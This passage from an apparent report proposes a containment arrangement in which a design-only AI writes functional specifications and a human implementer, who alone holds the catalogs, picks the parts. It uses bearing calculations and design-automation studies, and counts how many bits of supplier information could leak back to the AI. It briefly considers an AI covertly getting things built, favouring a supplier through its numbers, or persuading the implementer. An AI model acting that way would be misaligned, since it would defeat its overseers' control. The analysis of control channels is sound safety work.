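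Some requirements can favour particular suppliers without naming them. If a town's existing fittings suit only pipes with an outside diameter of 761 mm, the buyer has a good reason to ask for that size, but doing so in 1986 would have favoured firms already tooled for the Irish standard. The buyer could instead ask for pipes "with any adapters needed to connect to 761 mm fittings", which admits more bidders but adds joints that may leak.

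The phrase "or equivalent" leaves open what counts as equivalent. Uralita's pipes were strong enough for IS 188 but the wrong size, so they were equivalent for holding pressure but not for replacing an Irish pipe. Taylor Wessing advises buyers to state in advance how bidders can demonstrate equivalence, and advises bidders to offer evidence such as test results, compliance with other standards and data on the product's lifetime. Someone has to pay for those tests, and the buyer needs someone who can judge them. Ireland's practice was to examine materials only when they arrived at the site, which was too late to compare bids.

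Disagreements can take years to settle. The Dundalk judgment came two and a half years after the invitation to bid, and DYKA waited more than four and a half years after its first request to Fluvius for an answer that sent it back to the court in Ghent. These cases make neutral description look less successful than it is, because a tender that attracts several good bids and no complaint never reaches the court in Luxembourg. They are better evidence of how disputes start. Dundalk relied on a certificate without checking who held it, Fluvius named a material where it could have described a function, and the hospital in Cluj listed features that its preferred kind of robot already had.

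## Specifying functions and letting people choose the parts

Public buyers have to describe the product they need without naming a specific one, and a design-only AI could work under much the same rule. It would write functional specifications that state loads, lifetimes, fits and the envelope (the space a part may fill). The implementer would choose and buy parts that meet those specifications, and the AI would never see a catalog.

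Cleaning the training data keeps supplier information out of an AI before it starts work, and this arrangement would keep it out afterwards.

### Asking for a bearing without naming one

Suppose the AI is designing a conveyor drive and needs to support one end of a shaft. The support carries a steady sideways load of 1.5 kilonewtons, about the weight of two people. The shaft turns at 1,500 revolutions per minute and should run for 10,000 hours. Engineers usually estimate the life of a ball bearing with the formula

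L10 = (C/P)³ million revolutions,

where P is the load and C is the basic dynamic load rating, which the maker publishes. L10 is the life that 90% of a large group of identical bearings should reach. SKF gives a C of 14.8 kilonewtons for a version of the 6205, so

(14.8/1.5)³ ≈ 960 million revolutions.

The shaft makes 90,000 turns an hour, so this is about 10,700 hours, and the 6205 just meets the requirement.

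The AI can run the calculation backwards without knowing of any bearing. Ten thousand hours is 900 million turns, which requires

C ≥ 1.5 × 900^(1/3) ≈ 14.5 kilonewtons.

A request doesn't need to state the bearing's dynamic load rating, C. The implementer can work it out from the load, speed and life, and remains free to choose a different type of bearing. But a usable request also has to cover several other things that a part number would have settled.

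| The AI states | The implementer decides |
|---|---|
| 1.5 kN sideways, no load along the shaft | Type of bearing |
| 1,500 rpm for 10,000 hours, with 90% survival | Load rating |
| Shaft at least 22 mm thick | Bore |
| Bearing and housing together at most 80 mm across and 20 mm long | Outside diameter and width |
| Dusty air, 10 to 60 °C | Seals, grease and clearance |
| | Maker, seller, price and delivery date |

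The minimum shaft thickness shows why such details matter. McMaster-Carr lists a 6304-2RS bearing with the same 52 mm outside diameter and 15 mm width as a 6205-2RS, and a load rating about 14% higher. It would fit the same housing and last nearly 50% longer. But its bore is 20 mm, and a 20 mm shaft has about half the bending strength of a 25 mm one (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). An implementer who knew only the load and the life might reasonably buy the 6304 and end up with a broken shaft.

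If all 64 makers in the earlier examples offer something that meets the request, the request carries 0 bits of information about the supplier. It also contains fewer conventions than an ordinary drawing. The AI asked for at least 22 mm because the load required it, and the implementer rounded up to 25 mm because that is a common bore.

### A compiler from 1989

Engineers have divided the work this way before. *The Performance of a Mechanical Design "Compiler"* (Ward and Seering, 1989) described a program that translates a schematic into catalog numbers, as a software compiler translates human-readable code into machine instructions. The user draws the schematic, specifies what the machine must do and supplies a cost function, such as price plus half the weight. *A Partial Mechanical Design Compiler* (Ward, 1987) presented an earlier version that sometimes needed human help.

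In one example, an electric motor drives a pump, which moves two hydraulic cylinders through two valves. One cylinder has to push with any force up to 1,000 pounds at any speed up to 0.2 feet per second, and the other with up to 3,000 pounds at up to 0.15. The catalogs contained 7 power supplies, 36 motors, 13 pumps, 3 valves and 12 cylinders, so there were

7 × 36 × 13 × 3² × 12² = 4,245,696

combinations. The program didn't try them one at a time. It converted the requirements for each load into requirements for the parts behind it. For example, the first cylinder needs up to 1,000 × 0.2/550 ≈ 0.36 horsepower. The program then discarded whole groups of motors and pumps that couldn't supply enough. After about 20 minutes it returned the cheapest combination, which included motor number 31593.

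The person who draws the schematic doesn't need to know the catalogs, so a design-only AI could draw it while the implementer runs the program that contains the catalogs. Ward and Seering thought their program was probably more reliable than an average designer but less reliable than a very skilled one working on familiar problems, because skilled designers know things that catalogs leave out.

The program could not handle vibration. In a later book chapter, *Mechanical Design Compilers*, Ward recalled that it represented only the crudest geometry, such as the heights of connecting shafts. The 1989 paper left even a drawing of the base plate to a future version. The program therefore never had to account for how changing a bearing would change its housing.

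### A language model that writes the equations

In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (September 2026), Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp used GPT-5.5 to help design a small quadcopter and a robot that follows a line on the floor. GPT-5.5 wrote equations describing what the parts must do together. For example, an equation might require the robot's target speed to be no more than π times the wheel's diameter times the motor's revolutions per second. A human designer reviewed the equations, and then IBM's CP Optimizer, a conventional optimizer, picked the parts.

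To write the equations, GPT-5.5 received the robot's requirements, an example of the format and a list of component types such as motor, wheel and battery. For each type, it also received the names and units of the properties in the catalog, and how often the catalog gave a value for each property. It did not receive the individual products. This frequency mattered because the optimizer can only consider products that have a value for every property in the equations.

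The model received the catalogs' column headings and some statistics about the gaps, while the optimizer had the rows. The quadcopter has eight component types with 33 to 96 products each, for about 77 billion possible combinations. The line follower has seven types with 17 to 491 products each, for about 22 trillion combinations, and its final equations include 61 constraints.

For comparison, Wilhelm and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the complete catalogs and asked it to choose the parts itself. In 30 attempts, it never produced a design they could verify as feasible. Twenty-three designs broke at least one constraint, and the other seven used parts with missing data.

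This comparison is harsher on GPT-5.5 than it looks, because Wilhelm and colleagues judged the designs by the final equations, which GPT-5.5 hadn't seen when it chose the parts. An expert's separate set of equations for the line follower led to 69 optimal designs, and only 29 of these clearly met the constraints in the GPT-5.5 version. The two sets of equations differed most on battery life. Still, 0 out of 30 is much worse than 29 out of 69. Keeping the catalog from the model did no harm here, though the good results came from the optimizer and the human review, not from secrecy, which wasn't the aim.

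### Building without a parts list

An AI that never sees a catalog might design worse machines. The closest test is *LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build objects such as wheelchairs, ovens and robot arms in a 3D environment. The agent receives the object's name and a picture, and has to place the parts, declare the joints and materials, and give an order of assembly. Software and other AI models score the result out of 100 on several measures.

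The benchmark has three tiers. In Tier A, the agent may use only parts from a catalog. In Tier B, it may also create new parts, and in Tier C, it has no catalog and must create every part. The catalog is a pool of 3D shapes taken from existing models, with at least three times as many parts as the object needs. These parts are not for sale and have no manufacturers or prices.

Liu and colleagues compared the tiers on 25 objects. Qwen3-VL-32B, a fairly small open model, averaged 61.7 on soundness and design quality with catalog parts only, and 34.1 with no catalog. The strongest models did as well or better without a catalog, and when they had a choice they more often made their own parts. For them, being limited to the catalog could be more restrictive than having none, because it might not contain a part that quite suited the object.

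This is good news for a design-only AI, at least for shapes. But the benchmark doesn't test manufacturing tolerances, fastener strength or whether anyone could buy the parts, so an agent loses no points for inventing a 23.7 mm bearing.

The main results, on 200 objects in Tier B, are more worrying. GPT-6 Astra scored 88.5 for soundness and 74.0 for design quality but only 19.2 for whether the object would work. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on that last measure, at 22.1. In more than half of GPT-6 Astra's designs, at least half of the required parts were missing or in the wrong place. Claude Opus 5 made a toaster with a bread slot but no lever, timer or ejection mechanism. An AI that omits the lever from a design would presumably omit it from the specification too, and the implementer can only buy what the AI specifies.

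Spelling out the functions in the prompt raised the scores of the models' designs by 10.3 points for including the necessary parts and by 12.0 points for working. Some of this gain probably comes from telling the models what the graders will look for, since the added text and the grading sheet draw on the same Wikipedia articles. The gain still suggests that a complete functional specification helps whoever has to turn it into an object.

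### The housing has to fit the bearing

The AI's work and the implementer's are no longer separate once the implementer has chosen a bearing, because the AI also has to draw a housing with a hole that fits the bearing.

Suppose the AI's design requires at least 9 mm of metal around the bearing. If the implementer buys a 6205, the hole is 52 mm across and the housing 70 mm. With the stronger 6305, they are 62 mm and 80 mm. Both housings fit inside the envelope, but the larger one pushes its mounting bolts outwards, so the holes in the frame have to move too. The AI therefore seems to need to know which bearing the implementer bought before it can finish the drawing.

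The answer can identify the maker as well as the size. The bearing's outer ring rests against a shoulder in the housing, and the opening in that shoulder mustn't be too wide. Schaeffler's *6205 Deep groove ball bearing* allows an opening of up to 46.4 mm, while NSK's *6205 Single-Row Deep Groove Ball Bearings* allows 47 mm. If the implementer copies "46.4" from the data sheet into a message to the AI, the AI can tell that the bearing is Schaeffler's rather than NSK's. Writing "46 mm" instead would work for both bearings without revealing which maker it is.

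### Counting what the AI could learn

If the implementer could have chosen any of k parts and the AI learns which one it was, the answer conveys at most log2(k) bits. With 32 candidates that is 5 bits. If the AI revises its design and gets another answer, it can receive another 5, so 20 rounds can convey

20 × log2(32) = 100 bits.

This is an upper limit, reached only if all 32 parts are equally likely. If the implementer picks one popular part half the time and divides the remaining picks evenly among the other 31, each answer conveys about 3.5 bits on average, so 20 rounds convey about 70 bits.

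It takes 6 bits to pick out one supplier among 64, so 100 bits could in principle identify the suppliers of 16 parts. In practice, an AI would mostly learn about conventions and availability from the answers. If it is told "52 by 15 mm" and knows the bearing table, it can identify the bearing as a 6205, but not who made it. The answers would reveal more about suppliers for parts such as hinges and sensors, whose dimensions are often specific to one firm.

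The AI can also learn more from each answer by choosing its requests carefully. Suppose it asks for a load rating of 14.5 kilonewtons, then 15, then 15.5, changing nothing else. If the third request brings back a larger bearing, the AI has learned roughly how much the strongest available 6205 can carry. It needn't be plotting anything to do this, since an engineer who wants a lighter machine would try the same requests.

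A developer can at least stop the information from accumulating across projects by starting each one with a fresh copy of the AI and no record of earlier projects. Otherwise, a thousand projects at 100 bits each could supply 100,000 bits, enough to reconstruct a useful part of a catalog.

### Three ways to close the channel

The simplest remedy is to allow only one pass. The AI hands over its design and gets 0 bits of feedback about what happened. Anything that doesn't fit stays that way unless a person fixes it. If a machine has ten bought parts and each has a 95% chance of fitting the first time, the chance that they all fit is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

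The evidence on the value of revision is mixed. Wilhelm and colleagues checked the 43 best line followers from an early version of the equations against the final version. Only 24 were still feasible, and the final version had produced something better than every one of them. In LMBuild, however, three rounds of revision improved the scores by only about 2%.

Neither result quite measures how much is lost by allowing only a single pass. Wilhelm and colleagues' revisions added factors such as drag and measured friction, and LMBuild's agents received pictures of their designs and reports of colliding or loose parts. None of this information was about which products someone had bought. A developer could therefore allow plenty of revision for engineering reasons before the implementer opens a catalog, and only a single pass afterwards, which would probably keep most of the benefit.

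Generous envelopes are another remedy. The AI makes every housing 80 mm across, so that it has room for any bearing up to 62 mm, and the implementer bores the hole to suit. If the implementer then fits a 52 mm bearing, the cross-section of metal around it is

π/4 × (80² − 52²) ≈ 2,900 mm²

instead of about 1,720 mm² for a 70 mm housing, or 68% more. On a conveyor nobody would mind, but on a quadcopter the extra weight would matter a great deal.

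Ward and Seering worked out the logic of such margins in a companion paper, *Quantitative Inference in a Mechanical Design Compiler* (1989). Their example is an ice-cream stirrer that breaks if the torque on it exceeds 8 units. The available gearboxes multiply the motor's torque by 2 to 4. A motor that delivers more than 4 units would break the stirrer with any of these gearboxes, so the program can discard it before anyone has chosen a gearbox. Every conclusion holds for all the parts still under consideration, so the program never has to withdraw one when the choice narrows. A housing with room for every likely bearing also doesn't have to change when the bearing is chosen, but it requires extra metal rather than computing time.

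If a single envelope is too wasteful, the implementer could tell the AI only which of four size classes the bearing belongs to. This gives the AI at most 2 bits of information a round, or 40 bits over 20 rounds.

The last remedy is for the implementer to adapt the housing. The AI supplies a drawing with rules, such as "outside diameter = bearing diameter + 18 mm", instead of a finished drawing. The implementer enters the bearing diameter, 52 or 62 mm, without revealing it to the AI, and the CAD program redraws the housing and moves the bolt holes.

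Much of the software for this already exists. *ASSEMCAD* (Dong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe an assembly as a set of parts and the places where they attach, such as a hole and the shaft that goes in it. Conventional software then builds the parts, puts them together and checks for collisions and loose pieces. The system has 13 built-in generators for parts such as plates, brackets, stepped shafts and housings, and each one redraws its part when a dimension changes. Existing libraries supply standard screws, bearings and gears, and the language model writes a new generator when none of these will do.

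Dong and colleagues tested the system on written descriptions of 120 assemblies from the Fusion 360 Gallery. It produced a working file for 89.17% of them and preserved the intended structure for 87.50%. When GPT-5.5 wrote CAD code directly, the figures were 79.17% and 66.67%. A language model judged the structure by reading the code, which may favour a system that spells out every connection. Claude 4.8 produced working files for 85% of the assemblies but was judged to have preserved the structure for less than 1%, which seems too low to reflect the quality of its designs.

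The system also relies on 62 general engineering rules, for instance that two meshing spur gears have parallel axes. Most come from textbooks, and Dong and colleagues excluded statements with numerical specifications or that applied only to particular products. So people can write down a fair amount of engineering knowledge without including catalog data. But ASSEMCAD isn't a containment design, because its language model can request a standard bearing directly and the software sends reports of failed checks back to the model. An implementer could use similar software to swap a 6205 for a 6305 and rerun the checks without sending the report back.

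Adapting the housing takes skilled work. The rules won't cover everything, and when the larger housing collides with a gear, someone has to decide which of them to move and check that the result is still strong enough. The more often this happens, the more of the design the implementer does.

| Remedy | Most the AI can learn in 20 rounds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 bits | |
| One pass only | 0 bits | Misfits that nobody corrects |
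| Four size classes | 40 bits | Some extra size and weight |
| One generous envelope | 0 bits | 68% more metal around the bearing |
| Implementer adapts the housing | 0 bits | An engineer's time |

For most machines, it is probably best for the implementer to adapt the housing within a moderately generous envelope. The rules then handle the common cases, and the spare room prevents most collisions. A single pass alone makes sense for simple products, or where a developer is very worried about leaks.

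### Models that have already read the catalogs

One could object that this secrecy is pointless because a model trained on the open web has already been trained on information about the suppliers. GPT-5.5 and the other general-purpose models in these studies were almost certainly trained on thousands of data sheets. Given a 25 mm shaft and a rating of 14.5 kilonewtons, such a model could probably suggest a 6205 bearing and name several makers without access to a catalog.

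The objection is mostly right for these models. Withholding a catalog can't remove what a model learned in training, so a developer who wants an AI with no knowledge of suppliers has to filter its training data first. The containment design then keeps the AI from learning about them while it works.

The design helps less with a general-purpose model, but it still helps. The model's training data covers the industry up to a cutoff date, but it doesn't include which distributor this implementer uses, what is in the storeroom, what the parts cost now or when they will arrive. This current, local information would be more useful to an AI trying to get something built without its users' knowledge than the fact that SKF makes bearings.

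A model that can recall catalog data may also base a supposedly neutral specification on a particular product, and the numbers can reveal this. The conveyor calculation gives a minimum rating of 14.5 kilonewtons, so a request for 14.8 looks copied from SKF's data sheet.

Researchers could test how common this is by giving the same hundred design jobs to a general-purpose model and to one trained without supplier content, then having engineers count the products that meet each specification. If consistently fewer products met the general-purpose model's specifications, that model would probably be describing particular products from its training data.

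### One extra thousand hours

Another objection is that a detailed specification can point to one product even when the AI has no product in mind, as the requirements for the Dundalk pipes pointed to one firm. The bearing shows how easily this happens. The table applies the life formula to three makers' 6205s at 1.5 kilonewtons and 1,500 revolutions per minute.

| Maker | C (kN) | Life (hours) | Meets 10,000 | Meets 11,000 |
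|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKF | 14.8 | 10,700 | Yes | No |
| Schaeffler | 14.9 | 10,900 | Yes | No, but only just |
| NSK | 15.4 | 12,000 | Yes | Yes |

Strictly, a life of 11,000 hours needs a rating of about 14.95 kilonewtons, and only NSK's bearing has that. The extra thousand hours would therefore narrow three makers to one, which is log2(3) ≈ 1.6 bits. (Schaeffler's figure is for the plain bearing. A seller's figure for a sealed version was 15.9, which would pass.)

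But the life requirement is too precise. A bearing's life varies inversely with the cube of the load, so a 10% difference in life corresponds to a difference of only about 3% in load, and hardly anyone knows the load on a conveyor shaft that accurately. The AI could set a target of 11,000 hours and a minimum of 9,000, which all three makers could meet. It could also allow a 6305, which many firms make and which would last much longer. When only one product meets a specification, the reason is usually a combination of several tight requirements, and loosening any one of them may be enough to admit others.

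The implementer can check for this by counting the makers that meet each specification and reviewing any specification met by fewer than, say, three. The AI should explain each number in advance and say how far it can be relaxed, so that the implementer can relax it without another round of feedback.

If only one company makes a suitable sensor, as on the greenhouse circuit board, any accurate description of the sensor will point to that company, however it is worded. The implementer, who has the catalogs, will notice this, but an AI without them won't know whether its request matched one product or fifty. A narrow specification therefore limits the buyer's choice without teaching the AI anything about suppliers.

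### What stays outside the arrangement

The arrangement prevents the AI from placing orders and from writing a supplier's name on a drawing. If the model is filtered and gets no feedback, the arrangement also prevents it from learning a catalog while it works. An AI that tried to favour one firm would have to do so through the numbers it specifies, and an implementer who counts how many makers can meet them has a fair chance of catching it.

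Specifying functions instead of parts doesn't make the designs safe. A functional specification for a dangerous machine is as useful to a malicious implementer as an ordinary parts list, and perhaps more so, because it still works when a seller refuses to supply a particular part. It also doesn't protect the implementer from persuasion. An AI that understands people could use the reasons attached to its specifications to argue for something the implementer should refuse, even if it doesn't know what the parts cost.

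The arrangement also depends on the implementer's discipline over many projects. A tired engineer who can't get a housing to fit will be tempted to paste in the whole data sheet, with the maker's name at the top. A small program between the engineer and the AI could help by accepting only a few dimensions, rounded to the nearest millimetre.

Finished designs also leak information about suppliers, but more slowly. Once the implementer has bought everything, the project files contain the 6205 bearing, its maker and the distributor's order number. The files also show which designs worked, so a developer will want to train the next version of the AI on them. To keep the supplier information out of training, the developer would have to use the files from before the implementer chose the parts, or clean the finished ones as thoroughly as any other CAD dataset.
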